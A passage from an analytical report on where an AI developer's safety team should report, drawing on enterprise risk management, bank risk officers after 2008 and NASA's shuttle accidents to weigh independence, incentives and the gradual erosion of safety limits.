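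An invented example shows how much the choice matters. A company worth $100 billion can earn $500 million by releasing a model with a 0.1% chance of doing $1 trillion of harm to the public. The company can't lose more than it is worth.

| | Company's losses only | Public's losses included |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from release | $500 million | $500 million |
| Loss in a disaster | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
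| Expected loss | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Expected result | Gain of $400 million | Loss of $500 million |
| Chance of disaster at which release breaks even | 0.5% | 0.05% |

Release is clearly worthwhile on the company's own figures, but not once the count includes the public, unless users gain at least $500 million more from the model than they pay for it. Whenever the chance of disaster is between 0.05% and 0.5%, the company profits from a release that costs everyone else more than it earns. ERM doesn't create this incentive, since a chief executive advised by a standalone safety team would have it too, but ERM can make a calculation that leaves out the public look neutral.

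Legal liability would help somewhat, because without it the company might keep much of its value after a disaster, which would make release look even better. But even if the company lost all $100 billion, no court could collect the other $900 billion in damages. Penalties for near misses would avoid this limit, because the company could still afford to pay them.

Compulsory insurance could close more of the gap. Suppose the law made the company insure against harm beyond its own value, and insurers charged exactly the expected payout. Cover of $400 billion would cost $400 million, equal to the rest of the gain, so any larger requirement would make release unprofitable. Private insurers probably couldn't offer that much cover, and they would have to estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster. Insurance can also make a company less careful if the premium doesn't depend on its precautions.

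A board rule could change the result without changing the company's finances. The directors might forbid any release with more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of doing over $100 billion of public harm. This model's 0.1% chance is ten times that limit, so the rule would block it. However, testers probably can't tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.04% chance, and at 0.04% the release would be worthwhile even counting harm to the public. A rule about what the model can do in tests is probably easier to enforce than a rule about probabilities.

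Companies with similar evidence make different choices about whose losses to prevent first. After trials linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems, Merck withdrew it. Pfizer had similarly ambiguous evidence about its own drug, Celebrex, but kept selling it with a prominent warning, preserving billions of dollars in profit. Kaplan and Mikes attribute Merck's withdrawal to its stated value of putting patients first. That is a generous reading, since Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the lawsuits over Vioxx. Still, the comparison suggests that a company's priorities can matter more than its risk data.

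The investment bank Goldman Sachs shows how a risk function can protect the company but miss harm to others. Kaplan and Mikes list it among the banks whose strong risk functions helped them through the financial crisis. Board Agenda (2018), a magazine for company directors, agrees that the bank's risk tools contained its own losses, but points out that they gave managers no information about the firm's conflicts of interest.

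### Records that protect the people who write them

Individual employees can assess a risk even more narrowly, by counting only the harm they might suffer themselves. Power (2004), in *The Risk Management of Everything*, distinguishes primary risk from secondary risk. For an auditor, the primary risk is that a company's accounts are badly wrong, and the secondary risk is the blame and financial loss the auditor would suffer as a result. Power, an accounting professor, thinks organizations have been paying more and more attention to secondary risk.

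Power's explanation starts with rules that require staff to document what they do. Staff can get into trouble for breaking these rules even if nothing goes wrong, so they spend more time on records that would defend them later and word their opinions more cautiously. This is sensible for each person, so it is hard for any one organization to stop. For example, university references became so bland that employers hired consultants to look into applicants instead.

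In the malware case, the tester could list forty possible misuses so that nobody could say the report had missed one. The product executive could then document a meeting with the safety team and release the model unchanged. Neither step would make the model safer, but both people would have a good defense after an accident.

Power's lecture argues from examples and doesn't measure how often this happens. In *The Artefacts of Risk Management* (LSE, 2016), he writes that many studies have found staff attending as much to their own reputations as to the risks, and that defensible records may even increase overall risk. But he also accepts that checklists for pilots and surgeons save lives. Those checklists are used close to the moment of decision, while a risk register partly serves people who will judge the decision later. A test result that engineers must check before releasing a model seems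 more like the surgeon's checklist than a quarterly register entry does.

The financial crisis sharpened Power's criticism of ERM. In *The Risk Management of Nothing* (2009), he argues that boards and regulators understood risk appetite too narrowly, and that it should come from a continuing process that involves values as much as metrics. If he is right, a board that approves one number each January would also need to revisit it when an actual release tested that limit.

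### Banks that trusted numbers and banks that trusted judgment

Risk functions also differ in how much they trust their own numbers. For *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count*, Mikes (2011) conducted 75 interviews at two large banks, which she calls Fraser Bank and Goethebank, and 53 at five others. At Fraser Bank and three of the others, risk officers tried to measure risk as precisely as they could and centered their work on those measurements. At Goethebank and the remaining two, they used models as rough guides and relied more on experience and discussion.

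Fraser's risk staff had influence over pay because they measured risk, and the bank judged its businesses on profit after a charge for that risk. They were still vulnerable to politics. When they proposed a method that would have raised the charge for the fastest-growing business, that business fought it for two years, and the head of the team and his staff eventually left the bank. His successor, who came from the same business, won unanimous support for a method that increased charges across the board without a radical change for any one division.

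Measurement also limited what some risk officers thought they were responsible for. The chief risk officer of one bank left discussion of major changes in the economy to the chief executive and the board. After another bank lost heavily in the financial crisis, a risk director said he hadn't even suggested the decisions that might have prevented the losses, because "it's not my job".

Goethebank's risk officers took a wider view of their job. In its insurance business, risk committees spent 15 to 30 minutes on quantitative analysis and 45 to 90 minutes on special issues that nobody could quantify. Mikes found that risk officers regularly influenced major strategic decisions at Goethebank but not at Fraser.

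At another of the banks that relied on judgment, risk officers had to approve each large loan. One of them refused to lend to an American sugar company with good accounts because its survival depended on government subsidies. The subsidies ended and the company failed. Similarly, a company's past results may not reveal a new danger from an AI model.

Risk officers naturally remember the loans they were right to refuse, and Mikes didn't measure whether the banks that relied on judgment lost less money. Judgment can also weaken in good times. An officer at one of these banks described how loans that were unacceptable two years earlier had gradually become normal. And one CRO who relied on numbers still gained influence on strategy by bringing the board quick, imperfect figures for the bank's largest exposures.

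The habits of the risk function may matter as much to a safety team as the reporting line. In a risk function like Fraser's, safety staff would probably find it easy to report a test score but hard to get time to explain a well-founded suspicion. In a risk function like Goethebank's, they would have more time to explain it, but executives would have to trust their judgment.

### Different risks need different processes

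Kaplan and Mikes think companies go wrong when they manage every risk the same way. They divide risks into preventable, strategic and external ones. At an AI developer, a preventable risk might be an employee skipping a required test. The company gains nothing from this kind of risk, so rules and audits work well. Strategic risks are ones the company accepts for the sake of a return, such as releasing a more capable model. Managing these takes open argument in which people can challenge the plan. External risks, such as a rival's breakthrough, are outside the company's control, so it can only plan for them and limit the damage.

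A dangerous release is a strategic risk under this scheme, because the company chooses it for gain. The scheme gives no guidance for cases where the public bears most of the loss, but it explains why a compliance department good at catching skipped tests might be poor at questioning a launch. Kaplan, Leonard and Mikes (2020), in *Novel Risks*, add that routine management of known risks often prevents companies from recognizing new ones.

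The right process also depends on how fast the risk changes. JPL lost two Mars spacecraft in 1999, one after a mix-up between English and metric units. Its risk staff had been focusing on quality checklists. JPL then hired an experienced engineer to overhaul the process and had independent experts challenge each project's design. The experts could meet just once or twice a year because the physics behind the risks doesn't change during a mission.

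At JP Morgan's private bank, a single trade could change the risks, so risk managers worked beside the business and reported to both its executives and a central risk function. A frontier model can gain new abilities during a single training run, so the bank's arrangement looks more suitable than two meetings a year. Kaplan and Mikes warn that risk managers who work this closely with the business can "go native" and start helping to make deals instead of questioning them.

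### What ERM can offer a safety team

Most of these criticisms are about bad scoring or defensive paperwork, and COSO insists that ERM is more than a list of risks. A well-run program could give safety staff several things they often lack.

Money is probably the most useful thing a risk register can provide. At Hydro One, employees vote anonymously on the impact and likelihood of each risk and on the strength of existing controls, using a scale of 1 to 5. They then debate the results and name an owner for each major risk. The company allocates hundreds of millions of dollars of capital spending based on the risks they identify. Managers who might otherwise hide a problem have a reason to report it, because they want the funds to fix it. The scores have the faults that Cox describes, but employees use them to start a discussion rather than settle it. The ethics staff interviewed by Ahlawat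 and colleagues found problems easier to measure than to fix, so a budget for fixes could help more than better measurements.

Named owners and regular tracking make it harder to forget a warning. Volkswagen's Brazilian subsidiary keeps a card for each strategic risk, listing its warning signs, planned remedies and accountable manager. Executives see a summary of how many risks are critical and whether the situation is improving. In one example, 4 of the 11 risks to customer satisfaction were critical, an improvement on the previous quarter. A safety finding on such a card could survive a reorganization that moved its author, and internal auditors could check whether the owner had carried out the remedy. An AI company could do all this without ranking the risk of an epidemic against the risk of service outages.

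ERM can also give safety staff regular access to the board. Kaplan and Mikes write that at the banks that failed in the financial crisis, risk managers had little access to senior executives or directors, and executives routinely ignored their warnings. A safety team with a fixed place on a board committee's agenda wouldn't have to persuade the chief executive that each objection deserved a special meeting. It might also keep that place after a sympathetic executive left.

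ERM still needs support from the top. Kaplan and Mikes studied only risk programs that had lasted at least five years and had senior management's active backing, so their cases can't show what happens without it. The engineer who rebuilt JPL's risk process believed he got the authority and resources only because missions had failed first. Independence from the business doesn't replace that support. One bank's CRO complained of inheriting a risk function "so independent as to be totally irrelevant", which wrote criticisms after the fact.

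The evidence that ERM improves results is thinner than its popularity suggests. Consultants have reported that companies with more mature risk management earn more, but successful companies may simply have more money to spend on it. Kaplan and Mikes, who favor ERM, acknowledged in 2016 that academic studies had yet to confirm whether it adds value, and some research on banks has linked risk officers to greater risk-taking. "Value" in these studies also generally means value to the company. By that measure, a risk function that persuaded the company in the trillion-dollar example to release the model would have added $400 million in value.

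## Did independent risk functions make banks safer after 2008?

Paul Moore was head of regulatory risk at HBOS, one of Britain's largest banks, until its chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him in late 2004. Four years later HBOS needed a government rescue, and Lloyds took it over. In written evidence to a parliamentary committee in February 2009, Moore said he had warned the HBOS board that the bank was growing too fast and that its controls had not kept pace with its sales culture. He also said that Crosby had replaced him with a sales manager who had no experience of risk management.

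HBOS replied that it had asked the accounting firm KPMG to investigate the allegations in 2005 and that KPMG had found no merit in them. Moore objected that KPMG was also the bank's auditor and so wasn't independent. Crosby denied the allegations too, but he resigned as deputy chairman of the Financial Services Authority, the regulator that had supervised HBOS.

In 2013, a parliamentary commission on banking reported on the collapse of HBOS. Most of the losses came from corporate lending, overseas business and the bank's own investments. Moore had worried mainly about retail sales, so HBOS might have failed even if it had listened to him. But the commission called the risk function a "cardinal area of weakness". The heads of group risk had less standing than the heads of the lending divisions and little experience of risk work. They also knew any promotion would probably be to another part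 of the bank.

According to Moore, Crosby told him that the decision to dismiss him was Crosby's alone. Whatever Crosby's reasons, a risk officer has a strong incentive not to annoy a chief executive who can dismiss them without anyone else's approval. Many of the rules introduced after the crisis were meant to weaken that incentive.

### Rules to protect risk officers

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American banking law passed after the crisis, required publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board. Rules made under the act also required banks with at least $50 billion to appoint a chief risk officer (CRO). According to *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), the committee had to be separate from the board's other committees and meet at least once a quarter, with an independent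 chair and at least one expert in risk management. The CRO had to report to both the chief executive and the committee.

This double reporting line lets a CRO who loses an argument with the chief executive take it to the board. Suppose a chief executive wants to double the bank's lending to property developers, and the CRO thinks the bank couldn't survive a fall in property prices. A CRO who reports only to the chief executive would have to bypass the chief executive to tell the directors. A CRO who also reports to the committee will meet it within three months and is supposed to raise the matter there. But the chief executive still works with the CRO every day, and if the chief executive also controls the CRO's pay and can dismiss the CRO, few CROs will use their line to the board often.

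Other regulators dealt with pay and dismissal directly. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, issued "heightened standards" in 2014 for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The standards put the head of risk one level below the chief executive, with unrestricted access to the board. The board or its risk committee must approve that person's appointment, removal and pay, and nobody who runs a business line may oversee the risk function.

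The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervisors, published similar principles in 2015. A CRO should not be responsible for any business line or double as chief operating or finance officer. The board or its risk committee should approve the CRO's pay and dismissal. If a CRO leaves, the bank should announce it publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. Under these principles, Crosby would have needed the board's approval to dismiss a CRO, and HBOS would have had to tell the regulator why. But the principles are guidance, and each country decides how to apply them. They also protect the CRO rather than the CRO's staff, and Moore was not HBOS's most senior risk executive.

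American lawmakers and regulators have since narrowed the requirements. A 2018 law raised the threshold for a risk committee from $10 billion to $50 billion, and the Federal Reserve's 2019 rules raised the threshold for a chief risk officer to $100 billion.

CROs gained status as well as legal protection. Treasury & Risk's *Bank Risk Officers Earn Big Bucks* (2011) reported that Bank of America's CRO received $11.4 million in 2010, more than any other executive at the bank, and then became its chief financial officer. A promotion like that attracts able people to risk work. It can also bring back the problem the commission found at HBOS, because a CRO who hopes to run part of the business next has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

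Regulators built all this on very little evidence. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026) say in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* that they know of no study or economic theory from before the Dodd-Frank Act showing that compulsory risk committees would make the financial system more stable. The share of large US banks with such a committee rose from 20% in 2003 to more than 90% from 2014 onward, which allowed researchers to study what difference the committees made.

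### Strong risk functions and extreme losses

The best evidence for independent risk functions comes from *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, in which Ellul and Yerramilli studied 72 large US banks that held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They scored each bank's risk function every year from 1994 to 2009, using six measures taken mostly from the banks' public filings. They then checked whether banks with higher scores had smaller extreme losses the following year.

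| Measure | How a bank scores on it |
|---|---|
| CRO present | One official is responsible for risk across the whole company |
| CRO is an executive | The CRO is an executive officer |
| CRO is highly paid | The CRO is among the five best-paid executives |
| CRO's relative pay | The CRO's pay, excluding shares and options, as a share of the chief executive's total pay |
| Committee experience | At least one independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in finance |
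| Active committee | The committee meets more often than the average for all the banks |

Ellul and Yerramilli add these up with different weights:

index = w₁ × CRO present + w₂ × CRO is an executive + … + w₆ × active committee

The researchers set the weights by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the measures that varies most from bank to bank. Measures that tend to rise and fall together get the largest weights. This spares the researchers from deciding which measure matters most, but the weights don't depend on whether a measure prevents losses. If banks that pay their CRO well usually also make the CRO an executive, both measures will get large weights, even if only one of them prevents losses.

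The main outcome is tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 12 or 13 days. The average bank's tail risk was 4.7% a day. In one comparison between banks, tail risk was 5.4% lower at a bank whose index was one standard deviation higher (roughly the gap between an average bank and one in the top sixth). When Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself in other years, it was 13.2% lower. These reductions would bring the average fall on the worst days down from 4.7% to about 4.4% or 4.1%, which is useful but not enough to make a reckless bank safe.

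Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had about 11% lower tail risk during the crisis in 2007 and 2008, along with fewer bad loans and higher profits. Higher scores were also linked to smaller holdings of risky mortgage securities, but not after the researchers accounted for the disproportionate share held by the very largest banks.

### Did cautious banks just hire stronger risk officers?

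A cautious bank may take fewer risks and also pay its CRO well, in which case the CRO might add nothing. Ellul and Yerramilli found some signs of this. Banks that had the most extreme losses in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions in the following decade, and didn't strengthen them any more than other banks did. Those banks seem to have had an appetite for risk that lasted through the crisis.

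Risk functions would look less effective than they are if riskier banks built stronger ones. A bank that plans to trade heavily in derivatives needs a good CRO more than one that lends to local shops. The index was higher at banks with large derivatives businesses and thin financial cushions. A simple comparison between banks could therefore overstate or understate the effect of risk functions.

Comparing each bank with itself over time accounts for a permanent appetite for risk, but not for a change in that appetite. After a scare, directors might cut risky lending and promote the CRO in the same year. To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's index in later years from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000, which a later change in one bank's appetite for risk shouldn't affect. Banks with a higher predicted index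 still had lower tail risk, which makes a change in appetite a less likely explanation. But banks of similar size also face similar rules and business opportunities, which could affect both their risk functions and their losses. Ellul and Yerramilli think both explanations are probably true in part.

When the researchers separated the CRO's relative pay from the quality of the board's risk committee, lower extreme losses in the crisis were associated mainly with a better committee, and higher profits mainly with a better-paid CRO. When they compared each bank with itself over a longer period, neither feature alone was clearly linked to extreme losses. The benefit seems to come from the whole arrangement, so an AI developer that hired an expensive CRO but had an uninterested board might see little of it.

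### Seven banks with a line to the board

Only one of the main studies tests the reporting line itself. In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance During the Financial Crisis*, a 2010 draft of a paper published in 2012, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid collected data on how US banks organized risk management in 2006. They then measured the banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008 and their profits over 2007 and 2008.

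Across 372 banks, those with a chief risk officer (CRO) on the executive board or with a risk committee did no better than the rest. But in a group of 85 mostly larger banks, those whose CRO reported to the board had significantly better share returns and profits than other banks, while those whose CRO reported to the chief executive did significantly worse. Aebi and colleagues suggest that chief executives care mostly about growth, which raises their pay and prestige, so a CRO who answers to one will struggle to get attention for risk. They recommend that the CRO and the chief executive both report directly to the board.

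The comparison between chief risk officers (CROs) who reported to the board and those who reported to the chief executive is the one that matters for a safety team, but the sample is very small. Only seven of the 85 banks had a CRO who reported to the board, and six had one who reported to the chief executive. If one of the seven had done 70 percentage points worse, the group's average would have fallen by 10 points. The analysis also uses more than 20 other characteristics to explain the results of fewer than 90 banks, which makes it easier for a chance pattern to look significant. Banks that let their CRO report to the board in 2006 were unusual, and may have been careful in other ways too.

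Some of the other results should make reformers hesitate. Banks with more independent directors, or more directors from finance, had lower share returns in the crisis. Aebi and colleagues think such boards may have pushed executives to take risks that shareholders liked at the time. If so, a reporting line to the board helps only when the directors want to hear bad news. Having a risk committee was no advantage in itself, but among banks that had one, those whose committee met more often did better.

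### Could a chief risk officer increase risk?

In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), Pernell, Jung and Dobbin argue that chief risk officers (CROs) encouraged American banks to take on some of the risks the officers were supposed to control. Their study covers the 157 largest US banks from 1995 to 2010 and looks at derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or a borrower's ability to repay. According to the University of Toronto's description of the results, banks with a CRO were substantially more likely to use the riskier kinds of derivatives. The difference appeared in credit derivatives and in options and swaps that banks arranged privately with each other, but not in futures and forwards, which are older and simpler.

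The researchers propose two causes, the first being the agenda that CROs brought with them. Risk managers had been powerful in the troubled 1980s but lost influence in the boom of the 1990s, when few bankers feared disaster. They responded by presenting themselves as people who could raise profits. Their new goal was to get the highest return for a given amount of risk, which made an unused margin of safety a waste. Pernell told the American Sociological Association that CROs saw derivatives as tools to "bring risk up to the edge of allowable limits". When new laws in the early 2000s led banks to promote risk managers to executive posts, people with this outlook gained much more power.

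The other cause was the behavior of everyone else at the bank. Psychologists use the term "moral licensing" for the tendency of people who have done something good to feel freer to do something questionable afterwards. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin think organizations can behave in a similar way. Once a bank had appointed a CRO, the head of a trading desk could assume that someone else was looking after risk and pay less attention to it. This could happen even if the CRO was cautious.

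The two causes need different remedies. If the problem is the CRO's agenda, a board could tell the CRO to prevent large losses and base the CRO's pay on that goal. If managers are being less careful, the board would have to keep each of them personally responsible for the risks they take, whoever the CRO is. We can't tell from figures on derivatives holdings how much each cause contributed.

We can't conclude from these figures that CROs caused the rise, because a bank that plans to expand in complex derivatives has a good reason to hire a CRO first. The figures measure holdings rather than losses, and some banks use derivatives to reduce their risk. The theory also doesn't easily explain Canada, where many banks appointed CROs before the crisis but had much less trouble with derivatives. Pernell calls this a puzzle. Perhaps Canadian CROs had a different agenda, or their chief executives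 and investors kept them in check.

These results conflict less with Ellul and Yerramilli's than they seem to. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin looked at whether a bank had a CRO, while Ellul and Yerramilli's index depends heavily on how senior and well paid the CRO was and on what the board did. A bank with a strong risk function could also hold more derivatives and still lose less on its worst days. More worryingly, appointing a weak CRO may be worse than appointing none, because everyone else becomes less careful about risk and the CRO can't make up the difference.

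### Banks that had no choice

The Dodd-Frank Act offered a way to separate the effect of a risk function from the character of the banks that choose to have one. Some large banks already had a risk committee or a CRO when the act passed, and others had to create them. Balasubramanyan and colleagues compared the two groups before and after, using data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. Their measure was how much a bank's share price varied from day to day:

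effect = (change at banks forced to comply) − (change at banks that already complied)

Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as the end of the crisis or the act's other rules. The researchers compared 14 banks that had to create a risk committee with 38 that already had one, and found no effect. As a check, they compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with similar banks just below it, and again found no effect.

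Banks that had to appoint a chief risk officer (CRO) saw their risk rise by the equivalent of 23% of the typical level, relative to banks that already had one. But only four banks had to appoint a CRO, compared with 19 that already had one. The result also depends on the crisis years. Banks that already had a CRO or a risk committee saw a sharper rise in risk during the crisis, so their risk had further to fall afterwards. That fall could make the banks that had to appoint a CRO look riskier by comparison, even if the appointments didn't increase their risk.

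| Invented example | Daily variation before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks forced to appoint a CRO | 2.0% | 1.5% | −0.5 points |
| Banks that already had one | 3.0% | 1.5% | −1.5 points |

Both groups became safer, but risk fell less at banks that appointed a CRO, so the estimated effect of appointing one is −0.5 − (−1.5) = +1 point, which looks like an increase in risk. When Balasubramanyan and colleagues left out 2008 and 2009, the effect of CROs was no longer statistically significant. Their paper is therefore poor evidence that CROs make banks riskier, although someone could quote one of its figures to support that claim.

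The researchers later extended the data to 2018 and ran 120 versions of the analysis. According to their own summary, *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), risk was significantly lower in 3% of the tests and significantly higher in 14%, with no significant effect in the other 83%. Chance could easily produce the 3%. The 14% is harder to explain by chance, but many of the tests use the same few banks, so those 17 results aren't separate pieces of evidence.

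Independence may still matter. The 2019 paper counted a bank as having a CRO if an executive had the word "risk" in their title. Public filings did not show whether that person reported to both the chief executive and the committee, or had the necessary expertise. The study therefore tests whether requiring banks to fill the post helps, and provides little evidence about reporting lines. It also covers too few banks to detect small benefits. Risk fell at both groups of banks after 2010, and some of the act's other rules may have contributed.

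Stulz and colleagues found that large banks that chose to set up a risk committee before 2010 had lower tail risk afterwards, though their share prices varied more from day to day. Banks that set one up in 2010 or later, because they had to, saw no reduction in risk. Among the early group, raising the share of risk experts on the committee from zero to half was associated with a drop in non-performing loans of 0.25% of assets, half the average of 0.5%. However, banks that already had a committee in 2006 did no better in the crisis than those without one.

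A bank that sets up a risk committee voluntarily probably has directors who want to use it, so the law may have created committees that directors had no wish to use. The banks without committees may also not have needed them. Stulz and colleagues point out that a board can oversee a simple lending bank through its audit committee, since ordinary accounts show most of the risk. Large banks with complicated trading businesses were more likely to have set up a risk committee already.

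### What risk committees do with their time

Stulz and colleagues also interviewed 19 chairs of risk committees in 2017, 14 of them at banks. Almost all said that their main contact at the company was the CRO, usually without going through the chief executive. Several stressed that they needed to be able to hear about problems early by phone. This is some evidence that the committees do not exist only for show.

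The same interviews suggest that complying with the rules takes up much of the committees' attention. The chairs said that regulatory matters, such as preparing for an inspection or responding to the last one, took an average of 54% of meeting time. They also said they rarely disagreed with management about risk policy, with an average answer of 1.7 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5. This may be because the CRO and the chair settle most disagreements before the meeting, or because the committees are too agreeable. We can't tell which from the interviews, because the chairs were describing their own work.

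If a board committee met four times a year for three hours and spent the same 54% of its time on what the regulator had asked about, it would have about five and a half hours a year for everything else. A safety team that found a new danger in a model would have to compete for that time with every other risk to the company.

### Failures the rules did not prevent

Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) pointed out that JPMorgan had a risk committee and a chief risk officer when traders in London lost $6 billion in 2012. One loss at one bank proves little, since a good risk function makes disasters less likely but can't rule them out. Two later cases are more informative because investigators published detailed accounts of what the risk staff knew.

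Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion in March 2021 when its client Archegos collapsed. Archegos managed a single investor's fortune and had borrowed heavily to bet on a small number of shares. Credit Suisse had earned less than $20 million from it in 2020. The bank had risk limits, a chief risk officer and committees to oversee large clients. The law firm Paul, Weiss, which investigated for the board, found no fraud and no lack of information. Risk staff knew that Archegos had exceeded its limits for months, but they repeatedly gave the business unit more time to deal with it. The bank was still negotiating tougher terms when Archegos collapsed.

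Part of the explanation is where the risk staff sat in the organization. The team that monitored Archegos most closely was part of the business, and its head had previously managed the bank's sales relationship with the client. The central risk function was separate, but it had lost experienced people and did not press the matter with senior executives. Credit Suisse had both embedded and independent risk staff, and neither group stopped the trade. The limits were clear, but nobody had to act when Archegos broke them. An AI developer that sets a limit on a model's dangerous abilities would have the same problem if executives could keep granting extensions.

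Silicon Valley Bank, an American lender to technology companies, failed in March 2023. It had bought long-term bonds whose value fell as interest rates rose, while its depositors could withdraw their money at any time. Banking Dive notes that the bank had $212 billion in assets and no chief risk officer for much of 2022. The Federal Reserve's rules required a bank that size to have one. The post was empty for about eight months, while interest rates rose sharply.

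The vacancy probably wasn't the main cause of the bank's failure. The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review found that the bank had been breaking its internal limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, when it had a CRO. In April 2022, managers responded to one such breach by changing a model's assumption about how long depositors would leave their money. This lowered the measured risk, although the bank still owned the same bonds. Executives' bonuses depended on short-term profits and did not include any measure of risk.

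Supervisors had also noticed many of the bank's weaknesses and had 31 open findings against it when it failed, but they had been slow to force changes. A CRO with a direct line to the board might have objected to the new assumption, and the board might have listened. The rules required the bank to have a CRO, a committee and a limit, but didn't stop managers from adjusting the model until the bank was within the limit again.

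A safety team could face a similar choice. If a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, staff can add safeguards, or they can decide that the test was unrealistic and run an easier one. Sometimes the test is unrealistic, but the people who need the model to pass should not be the ones who decide that.

### What carries over to AI developers

The bank studies are moderately encouraging about strong risk functions but discouraging about compulsory job titles. A developer that moved its safety team under a CRO mainly to satisfy regulators or investors would resemble the banks that set up committees because the law required it, which saw no measurable reduction in risk. A developer whose directors wanted an independent opinion and had the expertise to understand it would be more like the banks that acted voluntarily.

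Moral licensing may carry over most easily, because it doesn't depend on anything peculiar to banking. Researchers who know that a safety team will test a model later could take less care while training it. This applies to a standalone safety unit as much as to a CRO, so it isn't an argument for leaving the team where it is. It also seems to conflict with research by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, which found that employers made more progress on diversity after putting someone in charge of it, even though Frank Dobbin worked on both studies. The difference may be that diversity staff were supposed to increase diversity, while many CROs had come to see their job as increasing returns.

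If that is right, the CRO's mandate matters at least as much as the reporting line. A CRO who is told to help the company take as much risk as its limits allow will treat a safety team's caution as an obstacle. An AI developer with such a CRO could release each model as soon as it scores just below the danger threshold, even though the tests are too crude to show whether the model is really below it. The board would have to tell the CRO to leave a margin of safety, and not count the unused margin as a failure.

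Banks also have three supports that AI developers mostly lack:

- **Supervisors.** Bank examiners can demand internal documents, compare one bank with its competitors and order changes. A CRO who loses an argument with the chief executive can expect an examiner to ask about it. Silicon Valley Bank shows that examiners can be slow, but regulators have far less experience of examining AI developers.
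- **Capital rules.** A bank has to pay for part of its lending with its shareholders' money, and riskier loans generally need more of it. When risk staff decide that a loan is more dangerous than it looked, the loan can therefore become more expensive for the bank. If a safety team decides the same about a model, the developer pays nothing extra unless it has chosen a rule of its own, such as the reserves of time and money that JPL requires for risky missions.
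- **Loss data.** Some borrowers default every year, so a bank can check its estimates. If it expects 2% of a group of loans to fail and 6% do, its method was wrong. A safety team can count how often users get past a safeguard, but it has no record of past AI catastrophes with which to check an estimate of the next one.

The lack of loss data weakens the case for a CRO from banking in particular. A CRO from banking would know how to run limits, committees and escalation, but many of the methods they trust depend on that data. Among the banks in Mikes's interviews, a CRO from one that relied on judgment would be better prepared than a CRO from one that relied on measurement.

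The studies also mostly measure losses to shareholders. Tail risk here concerns a bank's share price, and Aebi and colleagues looked at returns and profits. Shareholder losses are a tolerable substitute for public harm when studying banks, because a bank that ruins its shareholders may also need a rescue or set off a wider panic. They are less closely tied to public harm for an AI developer, as the example of the trillion-dollar disaster showed.

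Banking decisions are also easier to adjust. A bank can sell a risky position gradually. A developer that runs a model on its own servers has some of the same freedom, since it can restrict access or withdraw the model. But it can't take back a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work) once it has published them. An independent check before publishing weights is therefore worth more than it would be in a bank, because monitoring afterwards helps less.

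Some of the banks' rules would be easy to copy, though there is little evidence for them. A developer could require the board's approval to dismiss the head of safety or change that person's pay, and could announce any dismissal publicly, as the Basel principles recommend for CROs. It could give the head of safety regular meetings with a board committee without the chief executive present. It could also learn from Silicon Valley Bank by naming a deputy in advance and barring major releases while the job is vacant.

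## What do hazardous industries show about central and embedded safety staff?

NASA, BP and Boeing all gave safety staff or engineers new reporting lines after fatal accidents. Central safety staff report to a safety or engineering chief for the whole organization, but they can also be embedded, as BP's specialists were after 2010. In one respect these cases are closer to AI safety than the bank studies are, because the accidents killed people as well as costing shareholders money.

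### How NASA got used to a damaged seal

In 1967 a fire killed three astronauts in a test capsule, and Congress made NASA set up separate safety offices at its headquarters and space flight centers. But the offices' funding was linked to the programs they were supposed to oversee, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). NASA still had that structure in January 1986, when the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of the booster rockets, letting hot gas escape.

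Engineers had known for years that the O-rings were eroding. In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan attributes the decision to keep flying to the normalization of deviance, in which people accept a departure from their own standards so often that they no longer see it as one. At NASA this happened in small steps. The design allowed no erosion, but engineers found some after the second shuttle flight. They analyzed the damage, calculated that a seal could survive more of it, and approved the next launch, which set a precedent for later decisions.

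The flights that followed gave the engineers misleading evidence. A flight with erosion often came just before one with little or none, so they thought they had fixed the problem. When the damage was unusually bad, the conditions had also been unusual, so a repeat seemed unlikely. Eventually erosion became so common that they took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted.

NASA reviewed each launch at four levels, but the senior reviewers depended on the project engineers' analysis and mostly passed the same conclusion upward. Safety staff couldn't run their own tests to challenge that conclusion. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, because NASA's structure kept overseers from seeing how serious a well-known problem was, without anyone having to hide anything.

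An AI developer could gradually stop enforcing a safety limit in the same way. Suppose its rules forbid releasing a model that fulfils more than 1% of malicious test requests. A new model scores 1.2%, but the testers judge that the extra answers would help nobody, and the release goes smoothly. The next model scores 1.6%, which seems close to what the company accepted last time. A few releases later the score is 3%, and newer employees have never seen anyone enforce the 1% limit.

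After the Challenger accident, a presidential commission told NASA to create a safety office that reported to the agency's head and had direct authority over safety staff across the agency. NASA opened the office within months but didn't give it that authority, and the safety offices at the space flight centers still got most of their funding from the activities they checked. In 1990, Congress's auditors concluded that NASA still had no independent and effective safety organization. They recommended funding the safety offices centrally, but NASA did not do so.

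### What the Columbia board found

In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing another crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. Foam had damaged shuttles since the first flight in 1981, and NASA had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem.

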